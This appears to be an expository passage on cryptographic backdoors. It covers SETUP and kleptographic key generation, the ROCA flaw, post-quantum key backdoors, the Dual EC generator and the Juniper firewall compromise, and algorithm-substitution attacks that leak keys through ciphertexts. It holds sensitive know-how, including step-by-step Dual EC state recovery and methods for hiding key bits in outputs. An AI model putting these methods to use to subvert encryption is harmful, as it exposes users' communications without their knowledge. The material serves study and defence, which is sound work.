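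All copies of this device can be identical, whereas the counter-based chip needed a different starting count in each unit. A maker could therefore distribute the backdoor as an ordinary program, and customers who compared their copies would find no difference. If only some devices in a batch contain the backdoor, opening one of them does not help anyone recognise the others by their outputs. Young and Yung leave timing and power consumption to future work, so their proof of indistinguishability does not cover a tester who measures either.

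A device's memory can also reveal the attacks on Diffie–Hellman and the DSA. An honest device has no reason to keep c1 after the exchange, but a rigged one must store it until the next exchange, even if it loses power. Anyone who reads c1 from memory before then can also compute c2. The RSA attack doesn't need this storage, because the ciphertext and the key it reveals are parts of the same number.

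A standard could block the RSA attacks known in 2006 by requiring the device to generate half the bits of n from a seed, so that it could not write a ciphertext in those bits. Young and Yung cite this as a reason to improve public-key standards, although they also propose their backdoor as a key recovery system for organisations that need access to their own encrypted data.

### ROCA, a pattern anyone could see

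A flaw that came to light in 2017, known as ROCA, shows what happens when a key generator leaves a pattern that isn't encrypted. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, studied smartcards from the chipmaker Infineon. They couldn't get the source code or even the compiled code of its RSA library. But they could generate keys on the cards and export them, and they noticed that the primes left uneven remainders when divided by small numbers. From these statistics they worked out that every prime had the form

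p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen or more primes, depending on the key length, and only k and a vary. For a 512-bit key, M has 219 of the 256 bits in each prime. That leaves 37 bits for k and 62 for a, so there are about 2^99 possible primes instead of something close to 2^256.

The product of two such primes also leaves a power of 65537 as its remainder modulo M, so the pattern is visible in the public key. With M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, for example, the remainder of n could be any of 48 numbers, but only 12 of them are powers of 65537. An unaffected key would therefore match the pattern by chance a quarter of the time. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the product of the first 39 primes, the probability of a chance match is about 2^−154. The test takes microseconds. It flagged all three million affected keys that the researchers tried and none of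 a million keys from the OpenSSL library.

The pattern also made many of the keys easy to factor with a variant of Coppersmith's algorithm. On a single core of a server processor, the worst case was about two hours for a 512-bit key, 97 days for 1,024 bits and 141 years for 2,048 bits, and an attacker can spread the work over thousands of cores. A 3,072-bit key would take far longer to factor than a 4,096-bit one, which would itself take over a billion years, because the library used the same M for 3,072 bits as for 2,048 and so fixed a smaller share of each prime.

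Nemec and colleagues think Infineon most likely chose this form to generate primes faster on slow chips. They estimate that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and the security chips in computers. The library was in certified products, although Infineon supplied it only as compiled code, even for certification.

ROCA is close to the opposite of a SETUP, because black-box testing was enough to find it and anyone who found it could exploit it. Even so, the library had been in use since at least 2012, so a pattern that takes microseconds to check went unreported for about five years. Outsiders first had to think of looking for it, and a SETUP in the same library would have left no pattern for them to detect.

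### Keys for the post-quantum era

A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, so NIST has standardised replacements based on lattice problems. ML-KEM (originally Kyber) is a key encapsulation mechanism, and ML-DSA (originally Dilithium) is a signature scheme. The public keys of both contain a lot of random-looking data.

An ML-KEM private key is a list s of small numbers. The public key contains

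t = As + e mod 3329,

where A is a large public table of numbers and e is a list of small random errors that makes it hard to compute s from t. To save space, the public key contains a 32-byte public seed instead of A, from which anyone can generate the table. An honest device derives this public seed and a separate secret seed, which produces s and e, from a single private seed.

In a post to a NIST discussion forum, *ML-KEM / ML-DSA expanded key formats and trapdoors*, Lee (2025) describes how a dishonest vendor could exploit the public seed in ML-KEM. The device picks 24 random bytes and computes the private key from them. It then uses a hidden AES key to encrypt those bytes together with the words "trap" and "door" as markers. The 32-byte ciphertext becomes the public seed. The vendor decrypts the public seeds it sees, recognises its own devices by the markers, and recomputes their private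 keys. The same trick works for ML-DSA.

Anyone who extracts the AES key from a device can do this too, and Lee notes that the vendor could prevent it with public-key encryption. But the ciphertext must fit into 32 bytes. A point on an elliptic curve fits, and earlier researchers had built such a backdoor, but a quantum computer could break its encryption. Xia, Wang and Gu write in *Post-Quantum Backdoor for Kyber-KEM* that no known post-quantum scheme has ciphertexts that short.

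They hide the ciphertext in t instead. They use Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, whose ciphertexts can be as short as 768 bits. Each of the first 768 numbers in t carries one bit, which the attacker reads from whether the number is odd or even. The device sets the bit by its choice of error. Honest errors range from −2 to 2 and are even exactly half the time, so the device picks a random even error if the number already has the right parity and a random odd one if it doesn't. Since the ciphertext looks random, the errors have the same distribution as honest ones. Kyber-512, the smallest version, has only 512 numbers in t, which is too few.

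Because 3329 is odd, the range from 0 to 3328 contains one more even number than odd, and a number in an honestly generated t is even with probability 1665/3329, slightly more than half. Xia and colleagues criticise a rival design from 2024 that sets the parity of every number, which makes each number even exactly half the time. Counting the even numbers in the public keys would reveal this, but a tester would need about 130,000 keys with 768 numbers each to see a deviation of three standard errors. In the design of Xia and colleagues, the parity is occasionally wrong at the ends of the range, as the honest distribution requires, and the attacker tries both values for the doubtful bits.

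They are less convincing when they argue that the backdoor is hard to detect by timing because key generation still takes less than a millisecond. In their own measurements, the median for Kyber-768 rises from 28,397 processor cycles to 115,590, a fourfold increase that anyone who can run honest software on the same processor can measure.

Mandal, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware Implementation of Stealthy and Lightweight Backdoor for CRYSTALS-Kyber*, added a backdoor to a Kyber hardware accelerator on a reconfigurable chip, where it took up only 2% of the circuit's area. Kyber very occasionally fails to decrypt, and the backdoored version fails at a rate indistinguishable from the original's. That helps it pass functional tests, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody can distinguish its keys from ordinary ones.

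Signatures can hold even more hidden data than keys. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, hides between 2,272 and 4,448 bytes in a single ML-DSA signature, depending on the version. The wide channel in a DSA signature with a 160-bit q holds about 20 bytes. As in Simmons's wide channel, the receiver needs part of the signing key, so this isn't a SETUP on its own. A maker who already has that key through rigged key generation could use it.

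### Checking keys against their seed

The new standards also make a defence possible. If a device lets its owner export the private seed, she can regenerate the keys on another maker's device and check that the public key is the same. This check detects the backdoors of Lee and of Xia and colleagues, because no available seed produces the public keys these backdoors generate. Xia and colleagues recommend adding the check to the standard.

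Lee wanted to drop the expanded format in which many products store and exchange private keys, because it leaves out the seed. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein replied that adding another format to existing software had its own drawbacks, and that storing the seed alongside the expanded key would add only 32 bytes to several thousand. Either approach would allow the check, provided the device exports the seed. Many hardware security modules never export private keys, and Lee writes that the modules' owners can then only inspect the internals and trust the supply chain.

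The check also does not show where the seed came from. Lee argues that it still makes cheating harder, since he sees no way to compute the private key from a single public key unless the module has a limited stock of keys, which testing should reveal. This seems too optimistic. A module could draw its seeds from the counter-based generator, whose key the maker knows. The seeds would never repeat, and each key would pass the check. To recover a private key, the maker could generate the key pairs for the first million counts and look for the matching public key. At the speed that Xia and colleagues measured for honest key generation, this would take about ten seconds. This backdoor isn't a SETUP, but the customer can't detect it from the module's outputs.

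### No documented case in key generation

No SETUP appears to have been publicly documented in the key generation of a deployed product. *SoK* (Yeh, 2025), a survey of kleptographic attacks, traces a later wave of research to Dual EC, but Dual EC was a random number generator rather than a key generation algorithm.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist. A well-built SETUP would probably be discovered only if someone took a device apart, studied its code or leaked the maker's plans. Young and Yung describe reverse engineering as costly, and few customers pay for it.

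## The Dual EC random number generator and the Juniper break-in

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four pseudorandom number generators, one of which, Dual EC, allows a backdoor that only its owner can use. NIST removed Dual EC from the standard in 2015. By then dozens of commercial software libraries had included it, and an intruder had tampered with it in Juniper's firewalls.

### Two points on a curve

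In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A rule for adding points combines any two into a third. For a point P and a positive integer s, sP is the sum of s copies of P. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but as far as anyone knows, it can't feasibly find s from P and sP. Finding s is the discrete logarithm problem again, with points in place of powers of g.

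The Dual EC standard specifies a curve and two points on it, P and Q. On the curve P-256, the smallest of the three it offers, coordinates are 256 bits long. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and repeats two steps:

s′ = x(sP)

output = x(s′Q) without its top 16 bits,

where x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point. Each round produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

The number of points on the curve is prime, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply the point behind an output by it:

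d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P.

The x-coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state, which determines all later output. Young and Yung's attack on Diffie–Hellman works much the same way, with P as the attacker's public key and d as the private key. Dual EC is also an instance of the generator that Dodis and colleagues build from a key encapsulation mechanism, with s′Q as the ciphertext and s′P as the session key.

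The attacker doesn't see the top 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so he has to guess them:

1. He puts each of the 2^16 possible values in front of the 30 bytes he has seen.
2. For each resulting x, he checks whether x³ + ax + b has a square root modulo the prime. About half do. Each of these gives two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same next state, so he keeps one.
3. He multiplies each of the remaining 2^15 or so points by d and takes the x-coordinate as a candidate for the next state.
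4. He computes the next output from each candidate and compares it with what the generator really produces.

For example, take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1), d = 5 and P = 5Q = (9, 16), and let the generator drop the top two of five bits. Suppose its state is 8. The point 8Q is (13, 7), and its x-coordinate, 13, is 01101 in binary, so the output is 101, or 5. The next state is 6, because 8P = (6, 3).

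The attacker sees only the 5. Two numbers below 17 end in the bits 101, namely 5 and 13, and both are x-coordinates on the curve. Five times (5, 1) is (9, 16) and five times (13, 7) is (6, 3), so the next state is either 9 or 6. State 9 would output 7, and state 6 would output 0. The generator's next output is 0, so the attacker knows the state is 6.

In the real generator, two more bytes of output are nearly enough to identify the right candidate. Each wrong candidate matches them with probability 2^−16, so on average about 0.5 wrong candidates remain. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson report that 32 bytes identified the state in every experiment they ran. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) expected one or two candidates at this stage and never saw more than three.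 If more than one candidate remains, a little more output identifies the right one.

Whoever chooses the points P and Q can easily know d by picking it at random and setting Q = (1/d)P, where 1/d is the inverse of d modulo the number of points on the curve. A Q made this way has the same distribution as one picked honestly at random, so no test of the points can distinguish the two, even with unlimited computing power. Dual EC is therefore an exception to the rule that hiding a backdoor takes a hardness assumption. It needs one only to stop other people from computing d.

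An honest designer can remove the suspicion by computing Q from a hash of a published string, because then nobody gets to choose d.

### Who knew d

The existence of d is a mathematical fact. Shumow and Ferguson used their own Q to show by experiment that knowing d breaks the generator. The claim that someone knew the d for the standard's points is an inference.

The points came from the generator's designers at the NSA, as Kelsey reports in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides he presented for NIST in December 2013. NIST had little reason to invent this, since it reflects badly on its own standard.

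In October 2004, Kelsey had asked where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints the reply from Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer. Johnson wrote that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that one could also generate Q in an open way, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

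Taken literally, the reply means that the NSA knew d, at least when it made Q. The reply doesn't prove this, because every point on the curve is the public key for some private key, and Johnson may not have known how the agency made Q. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the ban on discussing the alternative.

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the trapdoor in a provisional patent application as early as January 2005. They proposed using it to give law enforcement access to encrypted traffic, and also explained how to prevent the trapdoor. The later international application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005, because the patent office had referred the provisional application to the Department of Defense for a secrecy review. The earliest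 response they cite from the NSA itself dates from April 2007, and none of this evidence establishes who held d.

Members of the standards committee also discussed the trapdoor in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST kept the points and added an appendix on how users could generate their own, but only products that used the original points could be certified.

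Shumow and Ferguson brought the problem to wide attention with a short conference talk in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they didn't know how Q was chosen. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. The generator was also very slow, and mathematicians had shown in 2006 that its output was measurably biased. Dropping far more bits would have reduced the bias and disabled the backdoor. Dropping half of each x-coordinate, for example, would have left the attacker with 2^128 guesses.

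A March 2007 revision made the backdoor more useful. Programs can mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, this often stopped the attack even if the attacker knew the extra input, because he could compute sP but not the multiple of P that the altered state would give. The revision updates the state once more at the end of each request. The attacker can compute this new state and then only has to guess the extra input.

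NIST said the revision was meant to protect earlier outputs if someone steals the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues object that a simpler change would have done this better. The revision is still weak evidence of intent, because none of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues later built depended on it.

The strongest evidence of intent is a New York Times report of 5 September 2013, based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. It said that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. The article did not name Dual EC, but its description of a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal flaw in 2007 fits only Dual EC. The report is a newspaper's interpretation of secret memos, so it is weaker evidence than the memos themselves would be.

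That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE library. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the default by examining the software, but the evidence for the payment and its purpose is the Reuters report. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, responded in 2014 that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. RSA had already warned developers against using Dual EC in September 2013, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

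Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to want anything so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own points. The certification rule is hard to reconcile with this explanation. George also said that nobody had generated their own parameters and shown the attack in real life, but Checkoway and colleagues had published such a demonstration a month earlier.

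It seems very likely that the NSA kept d, but the evidence for this is the agency's conduct and its reported aims. Nobody has published d or a message decrypted with it.

In September 2013, NIST told users to stop using Dual EC. The draft standard without it is dated 21 April 2014 and the final version 24 June 2015, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on the Project Bullrun website, which Bernstein and others run. In its announcement, NIST referred only to concerns that the generator "might contain a weakness". In a later review of what went wrong, Kelsey (2015) wrote that NIST had relied on the NSA for elliptic-curve expertise it lacked, and that the standard's editors had ignored or minimised outside feedback.

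### What the attack costs against real software

Knowing d helps an attacker only if the program reveals enough output. Checkoway and colleagues tested this in four implementations of TLS: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and OpenSSL. They gave each one a Q for which they knew d, then tried to decrypt recorded connections.

The certified OpenSSL module had a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, so perhaps nobody had ever used Dual EC in it. The researchers fixed the bug before testing the module. They ran all the attacks on a cluster with 16 processors.

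| Library and situation | What the attacker must guess | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, at up to 30 positions | 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using one connection | about 34 bits | 3 hours |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 16 bits, then the microsecond | 1 second |
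| Repaired OpenSSL, only the counter known | 16 bits, then the microsecond and process number | 83 minutes |

The backdoor is the same in every row, but the attack times differ by a factor of about 9,000. Most of the difference comes from choices that programmers presumably made for other reasons. A TLS server's nonce contains only 28 random bytes, because the other four hold the time. This is two bytes short of a full Dual EC output, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits instead of 16. BSAFE for C saves unused bytes for the next request, so the session identifier and the nonce, which are both public, contain consecutive bytes that together reveal a full output.

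SChannel generates its temporary private key before the nonce, and the attacker can run the generator forwards but not backwards. He therefore needs a nonce from an earlier connection or has to use the session identifier, part of which SChannel scrambles. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and the process ID into every request. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the worst-case time of 83 minutes, so a counter that could be anywhere up to a million would raise it to more than 160 years.

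If the server signs with DSA or its elliptic-curve version, an attacker who breaks a single connection also learns the signature's nonce and, as in the rigged wallets, the long-term signing key. The attacker can then impersonate the server.

An NSA employee co-wrote a 2008 proposal, Extended Random, that would have made TLS programs send longer nonces. The longer nonces would have reduced what an attacker exploiting Dual EC had to guess from 32 bits to 16. The Department of Defense requested and funded the proposal. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no security benefit in it and suggests that the NSA either wrongly believed it improved security or wanted to make attacks easier. BSAFE for Java contained code for Extended Random, but the code was disabled in the version that Checkoway and colleagues studied.

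We don't know how much traffic was exposed. Of 21.8 million web servers that answered a scan, 720 had the characteristic session identifier of BSAFE for Java. Another 2.7 million looked like SChannel, but SChannel uses Dual EC only if someone selects it. The scan could not identify servers running BSAFE for C in its default settings, and it did not cover other kinds of software.

### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

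In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies use these firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. Researchers compared the repaired software with the old version. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) traced the ability to decrypt VPN traffic to a change in Q.

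ScreenOS had used Dual EC since October 2008, with Juniper's own Q in place of the NSA's. Somebody replaced this Q with another before the releases of August and September 2012. The intruder also had to change the stored answer to a self-test, because the test would otherwise have failed. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) presume that whoever made the change knew the d for the new point.

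Juniper had said in 2013 that its use of Dual EC was safe, partly because ScreenOS used Dual EC output only to seed a second generator, ANSI X9.31. That would have hidden the output an attacker needed, but the code had a flaw. A subroutine filled a 32-byte buffer with Dual EC output and copied it into X9.31 as a seed and key. The main routine was then supposed to overwrite the buffer with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until a counter reached 32. The subroutine used the same counter and left it at 32, so the overwriting never began and ScreenOS released the raw Dual EC output.

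Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this routine still missed it, and the laboratory that certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator missed it too.

The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC also made other changes that helped an attacker. It lengthened the nonces in the VPN's key exchange from 20 bytes to 32. With a 20-byte nonce, the attacker would have had to guess the remaining 96 bits of the x-coordinate. The release also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the private key for the same connection. Since the attacker can only run the generator forwards, this order often lets him break a connection by recording only that connection.

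Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted VPN connections in three configurations, using only each connection's own traffic. But some older configurations also depend on a shared password, which the attacker has to know or guess.

As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. So many changes useful to an attacker in one release look suspicious, but the firmware doesn't reveal why the engineers made them, or whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q.

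### Taking over somebody else's backdoor

The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that only the agency can exploit. Dual EC fits the term as long as d stays secret. A reverse engineer who reads Q out of a firewall still can't use the backdoor, just as with a SETUP. But public-key cryptography does not protect the backdoor from someone who can change the code. The Juniper intruder didn't need the old d or any flaw in the mathematics, because replacing Q transferred access from anybody who held the old key to whoever held the new one.

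Replacing Q would have worked even if Juniper had generated its own Q honestly and nobody had ever known the old d. Adding a backdoor to ordinary encryption software usually requires new code, which a reviewer may notice. ScreenOS already contained the necessary code, so the attacker only had to change a random-looking number and the matching test answer.

The firewalls' output appears to have been just as random after the change as before, so black-box testing couldn't have revealed it. Comparing the constants in successive releases would have revealed it at once, but no one reported it for over three years. Juniper apparently didn't notice in 2013, when it told customers that ScreenOS used points the company had generated.

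The intruder's other addition, probably unrelated, was a fixed password that gave administrator access. Anyone who extracted it from the firmware could use it, and researchers found it soon after the announcement.

Checkoway and colleagues see the case as a warning about proposals to build law enforcement access into encryption. These proposals usually focus on protecting the decryption key, but an attacker who replaces the public key in the product doesn't need to steal the decryption key. They also suggest hashing random output before sending it as a nonce. Hashing would stop the attack on Dual EC, which needs the actual x-coordinate, but it wouldn't stop attacks on every backdoored generator.

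Juniper's first repair put its own Q back and left Dual EC in place. The company did not promise to remove the generator until the press had covered the researchers' findings. By November 2018, after a congressional hearing on the incident, it had still not explained how it chose its original Q.

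## Substituted encryption programs after the Snowden disclosures

The Juniper intruder only had to change a constant because ScreenOS already contained Dual EC. An attacker who can replace the whole encryption program doesn't need a weak standard. In an algorithm-substitution attack, he replaces a sound encryption scheme with a version that leaks the user's key through normal-looking ciphertexts.

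The term "algorithm substitution attack" comes from Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway's *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014), written in response to the Snowden disclosures. They had no evidence that any agency was carrying out such attacks, but thought it plausible. Their main example was closed-source software such as a web browser, but they also saw a risk for open-source libraries, partly because a rigged compiler could add a backdoor to clean code. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption* (Carnemolla and Di Raimondo, 2024) adds that people often install open-source software as ready-made binaries, which an attacker could alter in transit.

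### Who holds which key

Bellare and colleagues study symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share a key K. The substituted program also contains the attacker's key and may use public information that identifies the user, such as a network address. The receiver's honest program must still decrypt the substituted program's ciphertexts correctly, since users would soon notice if it didn't. Bellare and colleagues call this condition decryptability and require it of every attack they consider.

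They then define two versions of the distinguishing game. In both, a player chooses messages, receives their encryptions, and must decide whether the honest program or the substituted one produced them. In the detection game, the player is a user testing the software, who knows the users' keys but not the attacker's key. In the surveillance game, the player is the attacker, who knows his own key but not the users' keys. An ideal attack gives the attacker a large advantage in the surveillance game, while every efficient tester has a negligible advantage in the detection game.

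An encryption scheme counts as secure if the attacker has almost no advantage in the surveillance game, whichever decryptable program he substitutes. This is stricter than requiring that K stay secret, because a program that leaked anything useful to the attacker would also let him recognize it as his own.

The usual security proofs for encryption don't cover a substituted program. They show that messages are protected from people who don't know the secret key K, but the substituted program has K and can use it to shape the ciphertexts.

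### Hiding the key in the starting value

Many encryption schemes begin with a random starting value, called an initialisation vector, so that encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. The sender transmits this value unencrypted as part of the ciphertext. In the simplest attack, the substituted program encrypts the user's key K under the attacker's key and uses the result as its first starting value. The attacker then needs only that one ciphertext to recover K.

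Bellare and colleagues took the idea from a 2003 paper by Goh, Boneh, Pinkas and Golle on adding hidden key recovery to TLS and to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. That paper already described a hypothetical government persuading software vendors to distribute such programs.

The program has to record that it has already sent the key, because reusing the same starting value would look suspicious. If a restart erases this record, the program sends the same value again, and a tester can detect the attack by restarting the program.

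A second version needs no memory. For every message, the program picks a random position in the 128-bit key K. It combines the key bit at that position, the position itself (7 bits) and 120 random bits into a block, encrypts the block under the attacker's key, and uses the result as the starting value. The attacker decrypts each starting value and learns one bit of K. If the block cipher is secure, a tester who collects 2^40 starting values, about a trillion, has an advantage of at most about 2^−40 in distinguishing them from random values.

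### Drawing again until the ciphertext fits

The biased-ciphertext attack of Bellare and colleagues also works on schemes that don't reveal their starting value, because it uses the whole ciphertext. The attack relies on a function F that takes the attacker's key and a ciphertext and returns one bit. Without the attacker's key, that bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Suppose the next bit of K is 1. The program encrypts the user's message with fresh randomness and applies F to the ciphertext. It repeats this with new randomness until F returns 1, then sends the ciphertext. Each try succeeds with probability one half, so the program needs two tries per message on average. The attacker applies F to the intercepted ciphertext to recover the bit. Simmons's narrow channel also uses this method, known as rejection sampling, but checks the last bits of r instead of the output of F.

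Every ciphertext from the substituted program decrypts correctly because it is a genuine encryption of the message, which the honest program could also have produced. The substituted program only influences which of the possible ciphertexts it sends.

The ciphertexts also look normal. F divides the possible ciphertexts into two groups, and the program picks from one of them. To a tester who doesn't know the attacker's key, each ciphertext is equally likely to be in either group, so each appears with almost the same probability as with the original program. The only difference comes from the case in which all d possible ciphertexts are in the wrong group, which has probability 2^−d.

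Bellare and colleagues prove that after q ciphertexts the tester's advantage is at most q/2^d plus her advantage in distinguishing F from a random function. Seven bits of randomness per message are enough to give d = 128. The bound holds even if the tester knows K.

Their version of the program counts its messages and leaks one key bit per ciphertext, in order, so 128 ciphertexts reveal a 128-bit key. The count is also an input to F, so F divides the ciphertexts differently for each message. The attacker doesn't need to choose or know the messages, but he must know each ciphertext's position in the sequence. If he misses a few ciphertexts, he can guess the missing bits or wait for the program to start again from the first bit and leak them again.

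### Leaking without a memory

An honest program for a randomised scheme has no reason to keep a counter, so an owner who finds one in the program's memory might become suspicious. In 2015 Mihir Bellare, Joseph Jaeger and Daniel Kane published an attack that needs no counter. As Carnemolla and Di Raimondo describe it, F now returns a position between 1 and 128 as well as a bit. The program keeps encrypting until the bit equals the key bit at that position. This still takes two tries on average, and each ciphertext gives the attacker one bit of K at a random position.

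The price is that positions repeat. The first ciphertext always reveals something new, but when only one bit is missing, just one ciphertext in 128 helps. The average number of ciphertexts needed for the whole key is

128 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/128) ≈ 128 × 5.43 ≈ 695.

The attacker can stop much earlier if he is willing to search for the missing bits. After 240 ciphertexts he lacks about 20 on average, and he can try the million or so combinations against an intercepted message.

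The 2015 attack works on every randomised scheme that uses a reasonable amount of randomness. The proof for the 2014 attack also required that different random values lead to different ciphertexts, or at least that each ciphertext come from the same number of random values. The 2015 definition also gives the tester more power by letting her choose the keys, inspect the program's stored state after each encryption, and reset it whenever she likes. These powers don't help her detect a substituted program that stores nothing.

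Without a counter, however, F divides the ciphertexts in the same way every time, so the scheme needs far more randomness to hide the attack. Suppose a scheme uses seven bits of randomness, so each message has 128 possible ciphertexts under a given key. A tester who encrypts one message a thousand times would see nearly all 128 from an honest program but only about 64 from the substituted one. With 128 bits, she would have to encrypt the message around 2^64 times before repeated ciphertexts revealed the substitution.

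None of these definitions covers timing. A program that encrypts each message twice on average takes about twice as long as an honest one and draws twice as much randomness from the operating system, and an owner could measure either difference. If the scheme reveals its starting value, the attacker can avoid most of the extra time by applying F to that value alone, because the program then only has to redraw the starting value, not re-encrypt the whole message.

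The attacks described so far are not SETUPs, because the program contains the attacker's secret key. Bellare and colleagues say that small changes would extend their definitions to a program containing only the attacker's public key.

### Schemes with only one valid ciphertext

All these attacks exploit the program's freedom to choose among several valid ciphertexts. Bellare and colleagues therefore looked for schemes that don't allow this choice. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for any key, message, accompanying data and receiver state, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message.

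The substituted program's ciphertext must decrypt to the user's message, and only one ciphertext does, so the program has to send the same ciphertext as the honest program. The attacker's advantage in the surveillance game is therefore exactly zero. Unlike most results in cryptography, this one needs no hardness assumption.

A scheme can be deterministic without having unique ciphertexts. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo give the example of a program that always adds a row of zeros to its ciphertext. The receiver removes the zeros without checking them. An honest program produces only one ciphertext, but a substituted program could write the user's key in place of the zeros, and the message would still decrypt.

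A scheme without randomness can use a counter to stop repeated messages from producing identical ciphertexts. In one design by Bellare and colleagues, the sender puts the message's number in front of the message, encrypts both together and adds an authentication tag. The receiver keeps her own count and rejects the message if the numbers differ.

They also show how to get unique ciphertexts from standard schemes such as GCM, CCM and OCB by using a counter as the nonce. Everyday software could adopt this defence without giving up fast, established algorithms.

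### A program that waits for a secret input

Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering found a weakness in this guarantee in 2015. Suppose a program encrypts every message correctly except one, a random 128-bit string that only the attacker knows. When it encrypts that string, it appends the user's key to the ciphertext. A tester who tries a trillion messages has about a 2^−88 chance of finding the string, but the attacker only has to get the user to encrypt it. The program can also be written to leak the key when the data sent along with a message meets some condition, such as containing a particular network address or time.

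The 2014 theorem doesn't apply to this program, because the ciphertext with the appended key doesn't decrypt correctly. But an attacker has little reason to care about one failure among 2^128 possible messages. If he controls the network, he can remove the key before the ciphertext reaches the receiver. If the definition allowed a tiny rate of failure, no scheme could meet it, because the attack works on any encryption scheme, deterministic or not.

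Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering instead changed the definition so that the tester gets the user's key and a record of the messages and ciphertexts from a session in which the attacker tried to use his backdoor. A scheme is secure if a single test has at least as large an advantage as the attacker for every substituted program.

Schemes with unique ciphertexts also meet this definition. The tester encrypts each recorded message again with an honest program and compares the ciphertexts. Any difference reveals the substitution. If they all match, the attacker has learned nothing from them that an honest program wouldn't have revealed.

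This guarantee is weaker in practice than the original one seemed to be. The user needs an honest program to compare against, and spot checks would probably miss the one message that mattered. If she compares the ciphertexts only after sending them, the attacker may already have the key.

### Leaks from the receiver

In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering doubt that attackers can often plant such a trigger, because applications tend to fix the format of their messages and nonces are usually counters. This argument is weaker for a program that encrypts emails or files from strangers, since the attacker can send one containing the trigger. They avoid the problem by replacing the decryption program and leaving encryption unchanged. They target authenticated encryption schemes, in which the receiver rejects any altered ciphertext.

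Their first attack makes the receiver's program reject some valid ciphertexts. As in the 2015 attack, a keyed function assigns each ciphertext a position and a bit. If the bit matches the key at that position, the program rejects the ciphertext with some probability, such as 10%. An attacker who sees the sender transmit the data again knows that the receiver rejected the ciphertext, and so learns one bit of the key. In 10,000 simulated runs against AES-GCM, the attacker needed 13,921 ciphertexts on average.

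A tester would easily catch this version. The program rejects about one valid ciphertext in 20, so a hundred trial decryptions would reveal the fault more than 99% of the time. The attacker can lower the rejection rate, but he still needs about 695 rejections to recover the whole key, and a single one is enough to make a tester suspicious.

The second attack is much harder to detect, but the attacker has to send messages of his own:

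1. He intercepts a genuine ciphertext, scrambles it with his key and sends the result to the receiver.
2. The receiver's program fails to decrypt it, reverses the scrambling and tries again.
3. If the second try works, the program computes the position and bit that belong to the original ciphertext.
4. It accepts the message if the bit matches the key and rejects it otherwise. The attacker watches which of the two happens.

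The attacker sends only 128 scrambled messages, one for each bit of the key. He has to intercept about 695 genuine ciphertexts to find a suitable one for every bit position; the average in simulations was 695.05. Genuine ciphertexts always decrypt correctly, so a tester would notice something only by chance, by producing a forgery that becomes valid when unscrambled. With a 128-bit authentication tag, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 2^−128.

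Unique ciphertexts don't protect against this attack, because the 2014 theorem concerns what a substituted encryption program can send, and here the encryption program has not been substituted. *Substitution Attacks against Message Authentication*, a companion paper by Armour and Poettering, shows how similar methods can steal keys from programs that authenticate messages without encrypting them.

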